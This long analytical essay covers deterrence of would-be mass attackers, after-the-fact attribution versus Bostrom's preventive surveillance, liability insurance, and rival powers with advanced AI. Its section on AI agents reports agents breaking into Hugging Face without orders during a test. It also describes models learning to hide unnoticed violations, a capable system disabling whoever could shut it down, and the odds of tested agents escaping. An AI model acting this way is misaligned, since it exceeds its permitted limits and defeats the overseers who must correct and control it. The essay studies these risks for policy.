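Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to end the world, but they are reassured by how hard that would be to do alone. An attack on that scale currently needs several people who share a reason for it. Family loyalty and thrill-seeking draw recruits into ordinary terrorism, but they would hardly persuade anyone to help kill everybody. Only a few belief systems might. Some sects hold that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, and some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A few philosophers have discussed whether a duty to minimize suffering would imply ending all life, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this goal.

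People with such wishes have also been bad at fulfilling them. Aum looked for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device to cause earthquakes. Its most notorious attack, with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed thirteen people and injured thousands. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 planted propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students, but the bombs failed to explode. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that ambition has vastly exceeded capability, and they rate the chance of terrorists ending civilization as extremely low in the near to medium term.

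The mismatch may arise because desperate or delusional people seldom complete years of scientific training, while people who complete it usually have careers and families to lose. This protection is incomplete if the FBI was right that an Army scientist sent the anthrax letters, though the first letters did tell their readers to take penicillin. The protection also depends on the work remaining hard. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how gene editing and cheap DNA synthesis lower the skill required to alter a microbe. If one person with modest training could do what now takes a team, he would need neither colleagues who share his ideology nor a long career, and both of Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassurances would fail.

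Whether small groups can do ever more damage is disputed. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) writes that many people in technology believe they can, but that he has yet to see a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. According to Sandberg, nuclear weapons are no more lethal per dollar than assault rifles, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. The Daegu fire fits Kelly's claim well, since an arsonist in a crowded wooden theater could have killed as many people centuries ago.

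The historical record is a good reason to doubt claims that the danger is already growing fast. It is less informative about Bostrom's scenario, because the trend would stay flat until somebody discovered the easy method. The absence of past attempts also doesn't show how rare willing attackers are. Suppose 30,000 people have had the skill to start a deadly epidemic and none has tried. If one in 10,000 were willing, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only about 5 percent, so we could reasonably dismiss a rate that high. But the chance would be 74 percent if one in 100,000 were willing and 97 percent if one in a million were. The record can barely distinguish these last two rates, even though one implies ten times as many attackers as the other.

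Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". He sees no easy way to weigh a frightening but unlikely attack, which is a reason to give governments more power, against a frightening but unlikely tyranny, which is a reason not to.

### Can the residual shrink?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the membership of Bostrom's residual changes all the time, and that researchers should ask what experiences lead someone to join. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant part of it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, intrusive surveillance might create some of the enemies it was meant to catch, while programs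 that draw people out of extremist movements would reduce their number.

The general point is right, but the evidence for this particular cause is thin. It comes largely from a novel, which also has an American billionaire reach the same conclusion through environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan and turned violent after losing an election. The Columbine attackers and Kaczynski were Americans. Research on motives would probably help more against groups, which have to recruit and preach, than against solitary people with private grievances, who Torres thinks may be the most numerous potential attackers. The arithmetic above also limits what any such program could achieve once a dangerous ability was widespread.

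### Suicide attackers

People often cite suicide bombers as proof that some attackers can't be deterred. The 2002 US National Security Strategy took a similar position, stating that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) responds to the usual arguments for this view, which are that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they have no known location to retaliate against.

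One reply to the claim that terrorists are irrational is that, although individual members may be unstable, terrorist groups usually have ranked goals and choose methods that serve them. The willingness to die belongs mainly to the bomber. He may depend on financiers, bomb-makers and people who lend a house, many of whom are less committed. A major attack takes long preparation, and a threat that frightens off one of these people early may stop it. Punishing particular bombers achieves less, because a group with plenty of volunteers can replace them.

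For the most committed leaders, Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening their political goals rather than their lives. A powerful state may be able to decide whether a group's region gets self-government even if it can't find the group's leaders. But a threat works only if it comes with a believable offer that would leave the group better off for holding back. Both sides must therefore prefer some peaceful arrangement to a fight in which each does all the harm it can.

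Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims and made clear that they would stop if it worked with al-Qaeda or its Southeast Asian ally, Jemaah Islamiah. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this pressure might even persuade the group to share intelligence about al-Qaeda's operatives. Later events partly support their view. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders went on to run an autonomous regional government. But in 2015 Philippine police found a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker living in an area where the Front's fighters operated, and 44 officers died in the battle that followed.

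This strategy depends on the Front wanting something governments could give. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterrence is impossible when two sides' preferences are exactly opposed. Someone who wants civilization to end comes very close to that condition, and it is hard to imagine what anyone could offer him.

### Punishing the family

Israel tried to deter suicide bombers by destroying their homes. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, 150 suicide attacks killed 515 people in just under five years. The bombers died in their attacks, but many had parents, brothers and sisters who would need somewhere to live. In the inequality, the army was trying to raise S by harming people the attacker loved.

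In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) measured the effect of punitive house demolitions on suicide attacks by combining records of every such demolition between 2000 and 2005 with the home district of every suicide attacker. They compared each district with itself over time, removing changes common to all districts in a given month and allowing for curfews and for Palestinians killed by Israeli forces. They also used chance delays in the army's authorization of demolitions to check that other military operations weren't responsible for the effect.

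When punitive house demolitions in a district rose by one standard deviation, a typical month-to-month variation, the number of suicide attackers from that district fell by 11.7 percent in the following month. So at least some people who were prepared to die responded to a threat. The reduction was modest. An earlier version of the study, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010), reports that it faded with time and with distance from the demolished house, so a government that relied on this threat would have to keep carrying it out.

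The army also demolished houses because of where they stood, for example along the Egyptian border or near places from which militants fired rockets, whatever the owners had done. A rise of one standard deviation in these demolitions was followed by 48.7 percent more suicide attackers. The two percentages are based on different numbers of houses, and the records of location-based demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005. Still, it makes sense that the two kinds of demolition were followed by opposite changes. A family that may lose its home whether or not a son joins the militants is no safer if he stays out, and it has a new grievance.

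The figures may overstate the benefits of even the successful policy. Benmelech and colleagues warn that militants might have switched to other kinds of attack, which the study didn't count. An Israeli military committee concluded in 2005 that the hatred the demolitions caused outweighed their benefits, and the army stopped them for some years before resuming.

The moral objection is that demolitions punish people for what somebody else did. Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions "selective" because they target the homes of known offenders, but the offender may be dead, and those who lose the house may have known nothing of his plans. If they had helped him, the state could punish them for helping. Human rights organizations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the policy was a war crime. Israeli officials replied that military necessity allowed an exception to the Geneva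 Convention's ban on destroying property, and the court repeatedly declined to intervene. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, argues more broadly that deterring terrorists may work in theory but would require the United States to adopt policies that conflict with its values. A defender of demolitions could answer that the lives saved matter more than the houses, but that is difficult to argue when the effect is so small and short-lived.

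Punishing relatives could also deprive investigators of their best witnesses, because a family that expects to suffer once the truth comes out has a reason to keep quiet after an attack. Kaczynski's brother, whose own home was not under threat, recognized Kaczynski's writing and went to the authorities. Before an attack, the threat may have the opposite effect. Israeli officials say that some families contacted the army to stop a son's attack and save their house from demolition.

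The threat would in any case fail against the attacker who matters most in Bostrom's argument, the one who wants to kill everyone. He already intends his relatives to die, so threatening their house gives him no reason to stop.

### AI agents and their operators

Torres counts a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as a possible attacker in its own right, because it would decide for itself how to pursue its own goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, but they also attacked without orders.

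Finding and stopping agents like these is relatively easy for a company that keeps good records and can shut them down, so a and r could both be high. The problem is S, because an agent that ends with its task has little future to lose, and it is unclear whether the prospect of deletion would change its behavior. A test score did seem to matter to the Hugging Face agents. If an agent expected every run that broke the rules to score zero, it would gain nothing by breaking them. But those agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them, and they might have misjudged a penalty too.

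Developers can also penalize bad behavior during training. This changes what a model tends to do, so it is more like changing a would-be criminal's character than threatening him with jail. If developers penalize only the violations they notice, they may also teach the model to hide the rest.

A much more capable system might well care about being shut down, because that would keep it from reaching its goal. Torres points out that it wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, since they might be in its way. Threats could in principle influence such a system, but they would also give it a reason to disable whoever could carry them out.

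Punishment can still reach the company that runs the agents, because it has money and a reputation to lose. But the company didn't choose the attack, so a penalty can only influence how carefully it tries to prevent one. Suppose a test has a 1 percent chance of letting agents escape, and the company would have to pay $50 million if they did. Better isolation would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 0.1 percent. This would save the company an average of only $450,000 in penalties, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't do it. A penalty above about $111 million would persuade it, if it could pay that much.

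Even then, each test would carry a 0.1 percent chance of escape. If 1,000 such operators each ran one test a year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one group of agents escaped during the year, even though every operator took the precaution and none wanted an escape.

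## Could attribution replace preventive surveillance?

Some attackers ignore every threat, so Bostrom argues that governments may need to stop them before they act. That requires preventive surveillance, which means monitoring people closely enough in real time to stop an attack while it is being prepared. Attribution only requires investigators to reconstruct an attack after it has happened. The timber town's detectives do this without cameras in people's homes, but how far other places could copy them depends on how much one attack can destroy.

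### Recognizing a plot and reconstructing an attack

Bostrom thinks the chance of catching plotters in time depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation anyone could observe, and whether observers could distinguish it from behavior nobody wants to forbid. Police have a year to notice a group that needs a year in a laboratory, but only a few minutes to notice someone who needs one match, and until he strikes it he looks like someone about to light a stove.

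Identifying an attacker is easier after the attack than before it, because investigators know that somebody did it, and where and when. Suppose a town has a million residents and one arsonist, and a test based on movements and purchases flags 99 percent of arsonists and 0.1 percent of everyone else. If the police test the whole town before any fire, they flag about 1,000 innocent people and, almost certainly, the arsonist, so each flagged person has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty. If they wait for the fire and test only the 50 people who were on the street at the time, and the arsonist was one of them, a flagged person has about a 95 percent chance of being guilty. However, waiting means the police cannot use the test to prevent that fire.

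### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates thorough preventive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose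 the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know what monitoring everyone would cost today, but he supposes that the price falls to around $140 per person per year. He calculates that the total would then be less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. For the 7.7 billion people alive when he published the article, it would have been about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent of output adjusted for local prices and slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and the police and prison budgets that go with them.

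Whether $140 would be enough depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once every ten years, and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, about 46,000 officers working eight hours every day could handle them. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, the system would need about 170 million officers. At $10,000 a year each, their wages alone would exceed the budget.

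The software would also have to recognize preparations for attacks that nobody has seen before. Bostrom worries most about surprising discoveries, such as a blogger explaining how anyone could turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. The operators could update every tag within hours, but only if they read and understood the post before the first attacker did.

Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could release a pathogen that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without surveillance or an equally reliable safeguard, even a well-governed state that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy. He compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates. Global preventive surveillance would therefore need a way to compel governments as well as people.

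### How after-the-fact inspection could work

After-the-fact inspection means keeping records that investigators open only after an attack, to find out who carried it out. The FBI used a crude version against a pair of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. It obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near one of three banks when they were robbed, and looked for numbers on all three lists. It found one, which belonged to one of the robbers. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, point out that the FBI also collected the numbers of about 149,999 innocent people. Nobody outside the FBI knows whether it kept or shared those numbers, or investigated any of their owners.

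Segal and colleagues designed a procedure that would have found the robber without exposing the bystanders. It would use the ordinary records that phone companies already keep, and they explicitly exclude back doors into people's own devices. A repository stores copies of the records encrypted with the keys of several government agencies, so that no agency can read an entry alone.

The search starts with a warrant, which does not have to name anyone because a judge can authorize a search for whoever was near all three banks at the times of the robberies. The agencies receive the lists in encrypted form. At first, the same phone number looks different each time it appears, so nobody can match entries. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary layer under which identical numbers look identical. Once every agency has done this, they can see which encrypted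 entries appear on all three lists without knowing whose they are. They then decrypt only those entries.

If far more entries match than the agencies expected, any one of them can destroy its temporary key, and nobody learns anything until a judge approves a narrower warrant. Each agency can also count the searches and limit how many people a single warrant exposes. In Segal and colleagues' test with 150,000 entries, the procedure took ten and a half minutes, compared with nearly two hours for an earlier version.

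Investigators can narrow a list of suspects by comparing who was near each of several crimes. If 5 percent of a million residents are near each of three fires by chance, and their movements are independent, about 125 innocent people will appear on all three lists. After five fires, the expected number is less than one. But after a single fire the list has 50,000 names. A pathogen released once would also leave investigators with only one list, so they would have to compare it with other kinds of records. If 2,000 residents had bought a key ingredient, about 100 of them would also be on the list by chance. If one resident in a hundred had the necessary training, about one innocent person would fit all three descriptions. Purchase and training records can therefore matter as much as location records.

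Investigators may also want to know whom a suspect has been talking to, but if the average person contacts 30 others, following calls three steps out from one suspect takes in about 27,000 people. Segal and colleagues give the example of a suspect who phones the most popular pizza place in town, which puts everyone else who recently called it two steps away from him. They propose that each warrant state how many steps investigators may follow, and that even the names collected within that limit stay encrypted until investigators compare them with another list.

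The people who open the records need oversight. *VAMS* (2018) describes British practice at the time, when 95 percent of serious and organized criminal cases used communications data. No outsider reviewed police requests when they were made, but the phone companies' disclosures and the police's reasons went on file, and an independent commissioner audited them and published a yearly report. In Britain, an independent office now approves most requests beforehand. Segal and colleagues would also require the procedures to be public, so that citizens can read and challenge them, while the details of each investigation stay secret.

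*Seldom* (2024) proposes an anonymity network whose users authorities can sometimes unmask. It adds that the public must be able to see when a police force loses its access for abusing it, and that officials must be able to refuse to reveal the identity of a journalist or whistleblower. It also calls for quick access when danger is imminent, which conflicts with requiring keys from many agencies. If each of five agencies independently has a 95 percent chance of responding within an hour, all five do so only 77 percent of the time. A rogue official at one agency could also withhold its key to avoid being identified. Designers could let any four of the five agencies open the records, but abusing them would then take one fewer conspirator.

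Another way to prevent mass searches is to make each one expensive. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) would make every opening of a locked device costly and publicly visible. Around 1995, cryptographers suggested giving a trusted third party only part of each key, so that the police would have to pay for the computing power to find the rest. If each search cost $1,000, investigating 1,000 suspects would cost $1 million, but searching 300 million people would cost $300 billion. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, the $1,000 search will cost about a dollar after 25 years.

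### Less intrusive, or surveillance with a delay?

In the best case, after-the-fact inspection exposes almost nobody. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for arrangements that control who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it signals whether a bag is dangerous without revealing anything else inside. Most evidence reveals more than the investigator needs. Checking whether a suspect was on a certain street, for example, usually means watching a video that also shows everybody else. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem, and comparing encrypted lists largely solves it for phone records.

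Their framework also shows what the phone-record procedure doesn't guarantee. The procedure hides the lists from the agencies while they compare them, which Trask and colleagues call input privacy. But a match is useful evidence only if investigators can verify that the records came unaltered from the phone company and that the agencies compared them correctly. Somebody also has to control who may change the rules. Trask and colleagues warn that some privacy tools could reduce accountability. When nobody can read the data, outsiders may find it harder to notice that the police search one neighborhood far more than another.

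People also have more freedom if nobody acts on predictions about what they will do. Bostrom expects that, after an easily made weapon had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Investigators who wait for an attack have no reason to arrest anyone for what he might do. They still make mistakes, but they look for the few people responsible for each attack rather than screening the whole population for future attackers.

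The opposing view is that keeping the record is itself harmful. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist quoted in Schneier on Security's *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age* (2019), defends "ambient privacy", the value of letting the small details of daily life pass unremembered. On this view, even a sealed archive of everyone's movements and conversations does harm, because people who know they are being recorded may speak more carefully, whoever is entitled to listen. Bostrom accepts this drawback of the Panopticon, where he expects people to become "more guarded and blandly conventional". A file that can be opened only with a warrant probably inhibits people less than live monitoring, but nobody knows how much less.

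Another objection concerns security. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) argues that if every phone carried software to scan its files, even a dormant system waiting for a warrant would put all users at risk, because others could exploit it. An archive of phone records has the same weakness. Trask and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully solve what they call the copy problem. Once someone has a readable copy, no technology controls what they do with it, and only the threat of later punishment restrains them. That threat can at least deter the officials who open records, because they have careers to lose and a good log identifies them. After-the-fact inspection therefore relies on attribution to deter its own staff as well as attackers.

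Bostrom also considers a standby system, in which a government would build the means for intense, real-time surveillance in advance but use only a small part of them until a dangerous discovery made the rest necessary. He argues that a government might have only hours or days after such a discovery, while building a reliable system takes years. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could make a hasty, less well-intentioned one unnecessary in a crisis. He quotes an objection from Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain available to whoever came to power next. Bostrom concedes the point and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

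The two systems would give a future tyrant different powers. Dormant cameras hold no record of the past, but a tyrant could turn them on and use them to stop people from organizing. An archive wouldn't give a new government that power, but officials could search it for people who had attended a meeting they disapproved of five years ago. Deleting old records limits this danger but also limits attribution. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, it took almost seven years to settle on the right man, so a rule that deleted records after two years would probably have protected him.

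The difference between attribution and preventive surveillance could also disappear. Phone companies collect location records continuously, and a government allowed to open them immediately, without waiting for a crime, would have something close to live surveillance. Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard, with several independent parties who must all agree before the system operates. If each of five agencies had an independent 10 percent chance per decade of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance of all five falling in the same decade would be one in 100,000. But a tyrant who controls the government may capture them all at once, which would make the chance closer to 10 percent. Requiring agreement from courts, opposition parties or foreign institutions would help more than adding agencies from the same government.

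After-the-fact inspection therefore seems clearly less intrusive than preventive surveillance while its rules hold, but only somewhat safer if they fail. That is still a strong reason to prefer it wherever it works well enough.

### When attribution is good enough

Attribution can replace preventive surveillance if the threat of punishment deters nearly everyone who could attack, if society can withstand the attacks that still occur, and if enough people and institutions survive to identify and punish the attacker. Each condition can fail while the others hold. A terrorist with an ordinary bomb may be impossible to deter, but a country can survive his attack. A government planning a disarming nuclear strike may greatly fear punishment but still attack because it expects to destroy the means of punishing it.

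Pollution meets all three conditions. Bostrom imagines a world where greenhouse gases do far more damage than they do in ours, and he sees no need for preventive surveillance even there. Polluters want money or convenience, so fines can deter them. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so officials can punish a factory this year and prevent next year's pollution. A few cheats also don't matter much, because if 2 percent of factories evade the rules, the world gets roughly 2 percent of the emissions the rules were supposed to prevent.

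The main difference between pollution and a single pathogen release is whether the damage adds up gradually or arrives all at once, rather than how much there is in the end. If 2 percent of the people able to make the pathogen evade the rules, the world may still get the entire epidemic. The attacker may not care what happens to him, the harm can spread before investigators know that anyone caused it, and catching him doesn't undo the release.

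The third condition also limits punishment for accidents. Nobody could sue a company whose AI system had killed everyone, so the fear of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid that outcome. In an interview in AXRP's *28* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, with damages that also reflect how much worse things might have gone. Suppose a risky test has one chance in 1,000 of causing a small, survivable disaster, and one in 100,000 of causing a loss of $1 trillion, which the company could never pay. The larger risk costs the public $10 million per test on average. To make the company account for that risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the small disaster.

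Weil's idea is to punish companies while somebody is still there to do it. This works only if small disasters come first and the precautions that prevent them also prevent large ones. A company that avoided small accidents through luck or good conduct would face no penalty for the large risk. A company that was penalized would also need to have $10 billion to pay.

### Ten attacks a decade

The size of a single attack can reverse the answer even if nothing else changes. Suppose investigators identify every attacker and courts punish them all, but ten undeterred people still attack each decade. Suppose also that a Panopticon costing $1.1 trillion a year would stop all ten.

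If each attack kills 100 people, 1,000 people die per decade. Capturing the attackers prevents them from trying again and gives families some justice. Preventing the deaths with the Panopticon would cost $11 billion per life, about a thousand times the roughly $10 million at which American regulators commonly value saving a life. Most people would rightly prefer to live with the attacks.

If one attack a year kills 100 million people, a billion people die per decade, about an eighth of humanity. The Panopticon would then cost $11,000 per life saved, which is a low price. Perfect attribution does not change these figures. To reduce such attacks to one per century, defenders would have to stop 99 of every 100 beforehand.

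On financial grounds alone, the Panopticon becomes worthwhile once each attack kills about 110,000 people. Bostrom's savings on ordinary crime would lower that threshold, while any value we place on privacy would raise it, and the risk of tyranny could too. If the Panopticon increased the chance of a regime that killed 50 million people by one percentage point per decade, it would cause 500,000 deaths per decade on average, as many as ten attacks that killed 50,000 people each. Nobody can estimate that risk well, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh preventing a billion deaths, while a much smaller risk could outweigh preventing a thousand.

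The example favors preventive surveillance by assuming that it works perfectly and by leaving out the people whom punishment already deters. Suppose 1,000 people per decade would attack if nobody punished them, and surveillance stops 99 percent of plots. Without punishment, an average of ten attacks succeed. If punishment deters all but ten of those people, the average falls to 0.1. A country that installed cameras but neglected its courts would lose most of that deterrence, so surveillance can't replace punishment either.

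### Controlling the few things that matter most

Some preventive measures target particular materials and skills instead of monitoring everyone. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could monitor their staff at work. Since the anthrax letters, American institutions that hold such pathogens have had to assess the people with access to them.

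These controls also make attribution easier. If a DNA company keeps its order records, investigators can check which customers ordered sequences found in a pathogen. A laboratory's access log can reduce hundreds of suspects to a handful. The controls mainly burden people in one line of work rather than everyone who owns a phone. They are probably the best use of effort for a government unwilling to watch its whole population.

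Access controls fail when the ingredients are widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment. Attackers can also look for a country with laxer rules. American rules focus on samples of microorganisms, but the greater danger increasingly comes from information, which is much harder to control.

Bostrom also mentions a partial Panopticon, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Tagging 100,000 people at $140 each would cost $14 million a year. A milder measure would bar people under weak suspicion from buying the equipment needed for an attack. Either measure might stop someone who had threatened an attack or joined a violent sect, but would not stop a lone attacker who had never raised concern.

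### Compulsory insurance

Robin Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, published on Overcoming Bias, proposes letting individuals choose between monitoring and punishment. Everyone would have to buy insurance covering at least a few million dollars of liability for crimes, much as drivers must insure against accidents. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, which the insurer would pay. Private bounty hunters would collect evidence, present it in court, and receive a reward for each conviction.

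If insurers paid their clients' criminal fines, they would have a reason to prevent the crimes. Suppose a client has a 1 percent chance each year of committing an offense with a $1 million fine. The insurer must charge at least $10,000 a year to break even. If an ankle bracelet would cut the chance to 0.1 percent, the insurer could lower the premium by up to $9,000 for a client who wore one. A client who hated being watched might instead agree to go to prison if convicted, provided that this threat reduced his chance of offending as much as the bracelet would. Each person could choose the mixture of surveillance and punishment he minded least.

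In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that the fine determines how hard people and their insurers try to avoid a crime, while the bounty determines how hard hunters work to solve it. In the inequality, the fine affects S and the bounty affects a. He suggests that the bounty could grow with the time since the crime, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones eventually attract a hunter. Competing hunters could also catch each other's crimes, which he hopes would prevent the kind of cover-ups that protect corrupt police officers.

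Shavell pointed out that people with few assets have little reason to buy insurance, and making it compulsory deals with that problem. One reader objected that people who had little control over their premiums would treat them as a cost of doing illegal business. That would be true if everyone paid the same premium, but insurers who priced each client separately would charge a habitual burglar far more. The more serious difficulty is that poor people would often have to give up privacy to afford insurance. Hanson expects that someone with many convictions might be able to afford it only by living on a gated work farm, though he notes that the same person might be in prison today and that governments could subsidize premiums.

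Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, show that insurance can also lead outsiders to cause losses so they can get money from the people it covers. Kidnapping insurance is one example. In Hanson's system, a bounty hunter could profit by framing an innocent client, though the client's insurer would have a motive to expose the hunter. Hanson warns that large gaps between fines and bounties could induce hunters or governments to create crimes. He is also unsure how much access hunters should have to private information, so paying for attribution might bring back some of the intrusion it was supposed to avoid.

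Insurers' potential losses are too small to make them guard against catastrophes. Suppose a client with a clean record has a one-in-a-million chance each year of committing a mass murder, and that his insurer would lose $5 million if he did. The expected loss is $5 a year, so the insurer wouldn't pay for a $140 tag even if it removed the risk entirely. Higher coverage limits would change this for large organizations. A reply to a similar proposal of Hanson's for AI, *foom liability*, recommends that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, partly because insurers would have better reasons than politicians to study the risks carefully. At $10 million per life, even $100 billion covers only 10,000 deaths. Covering 100 million deaths would take $1,000 trillion, more than eight times the world's annual output. The insurer would be in the same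 position as Shavell's electric utility.

The table below applies to individuals, groups and companies, and assumes that investigators are good at their work.

| Attacker | About 100 deaths per attack | About 100,000 deaths per attack | 100 million deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates, and has much to lose | Attribution can replace surveillance. | Attribution deters him; access controls guard against a misjudgment. | Access controls and close checks on everyone who holds the means, since one misjudgment is too many. |
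| Calculates, but has little to lose | Attribution with some denial, or compulsory insurance. | Access controls, because the harm exceeds any likely insurance. | Prevention before the attack. |
| Causes harm by carelessness, such as a company testing AI agents | Liability and compulsory insurance. | Insurance in the billions, with inspections before risky tests. | Enforced safety rules beforehand, because no insurer could pay. |
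| Stays out of reach or leaves too little evidence | Ordinary defenses, with better records and extradition. | Access controls, with records that shorten the list of suspects. | Prevention before the attack. |
| Ignores punishment | Attribution stops repeat attacks, and society bears the rest. | Access controls, and monitoring of people who have given specific cause for concern. | Prevention that works almost every time; attribution comes too late. |

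## Rival powers with advanced AI, on Earth and between stars

Governments can jail arsonists and make companies buy insurance, but no court has that kind of power over the United States or China. If advanced AI gives such powers weapons that nobody can block, each one's safety will depend on what its rivals expect to happen to them if they attack. People disagree about whether many independent powers could live safely this way, or whether one power would have to control the weapons.

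### Peace without a single enforcer

The pessimistic view is that if attacks take few resources and cannot be stopped, and no higher authority exists, each power should expect the others to attack and should try to attack first. On this view, peace between countries depends on a dominant state that can punish the rest, as peace within a country depends on the police.

The argument for having several powers rather than one is that peace requires potential attackers to expect that they will be detected and face consequences, and a single enforcer is only one way to create that expectation. People drop a friend who cheats them, and employers avoid someone with a record of bad work, without waiting for a judge. States can likewise stop trading with an aggressor, cancel agreements with it or arm its victim.

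Losing the benefits of cooperation can hurt more than any formal penalty. Suppose a power could gain 100 from an attack nobody can block, and would lose 40 under the worst sanctions others would impose. Sanctions alone could not deter it, even if they were certain. But if it would also lose trade it expects to be worth 10 a year for 20 years, its total loss would be 240. It should then hold back if the chance of being identified and punished is above 42 percent. The threat of losing trade is much weaker against a state as isolated as North Korea.

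Punishment also depends less on one government's resolve when several powers could carry it out. If each of five other powers had an independent 50 percent chance of punishing an attack, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one would do so. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because each may hope that another will punish the attacker instead, and the attacker's allies may reject the evidence.

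Large attacks should be the easiest to deter in this way, as Lindsay argued about hacking. In 2009 the computer security specialist Richard Bejtlich described an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder. David Bianco, another specialist, called it the "attacker's dilemma" because an attacker has to get every step right. Any participant can also expose the plan, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programs. If each of 200 participants has a 1 percent chance of revealing a plan, it has only a 13 percent chance of staying secret.

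Defenders can add to the attacker's doubts by hiding their methods of detection. A risk deters attackers only if they know about it, but a government can publicize its successes without revealing how it achieved them.

The same group of powers could settle into either peace or conflict. Suppose that refraining from attack is worth 10 to a power if all the others also refrain, and proportionally less if only some do, while attacking is always worth 4. Each power then refrains if it expects more than 40 percent of the others to. If half are peaceful, the rest have a reason to join them, but if a crisis reduces the share to 30 percent, the peaceful ones have a reason to attack. Peace could therefore survive a few spiteful governments, but it could collapse quickly if many governments lost confidence in it.

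### How AI could hide an attacker

AI could weaken the expectation that attackers will be detected. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that confident attribution could become impossible in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. AI might help attackers develop weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or pathogens that cause no symptoms for a long time. Attackers could also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible.

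Investigators of an attack with a slow pathogen have to work with old evidence. If people fall ill two years after a release, the travel records that would have identified the attacker may no longer exist, and infected people may have moved to dozens of countries.

Disinformation can also make genuine evidence less useful. Suppose investigators are evenly split on whether a government ordered an attack, and then they obtain a recording of its officials discussing the plan. If such recordings turn up after half of the attacks a government orders and after only 1 percent of those it doesn't, the investigators should be 98 percent sure that it ordered this one. If easily made forgeries raise that 1 percent to 25 percent, they should be only 67 percent sure, even if this recording is genuine. The timber town's court, which requires more than 75 percent, would have to let the suspect go.

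AI also lets attackers use fewer accomplices. If software does the work of 195 of the 200 participants in the earlier example, the chance that somebody exposes the plan falls from 87 to 5 percent. But AI can also help investigators search records faster, as it did at Hugging Face. That helps most when an attacker has left traces that nobody had time to read.

Governments could also start blaming their AI systems for attacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, so a state whose systems attacked another country could plausibly claim that they, too, had acted without orders. If investigators are 90 percent sure which country an attack came from, and 30 percent of such attacks are unordered, they can be only 63 percent sure that the country's government ordered the attack.

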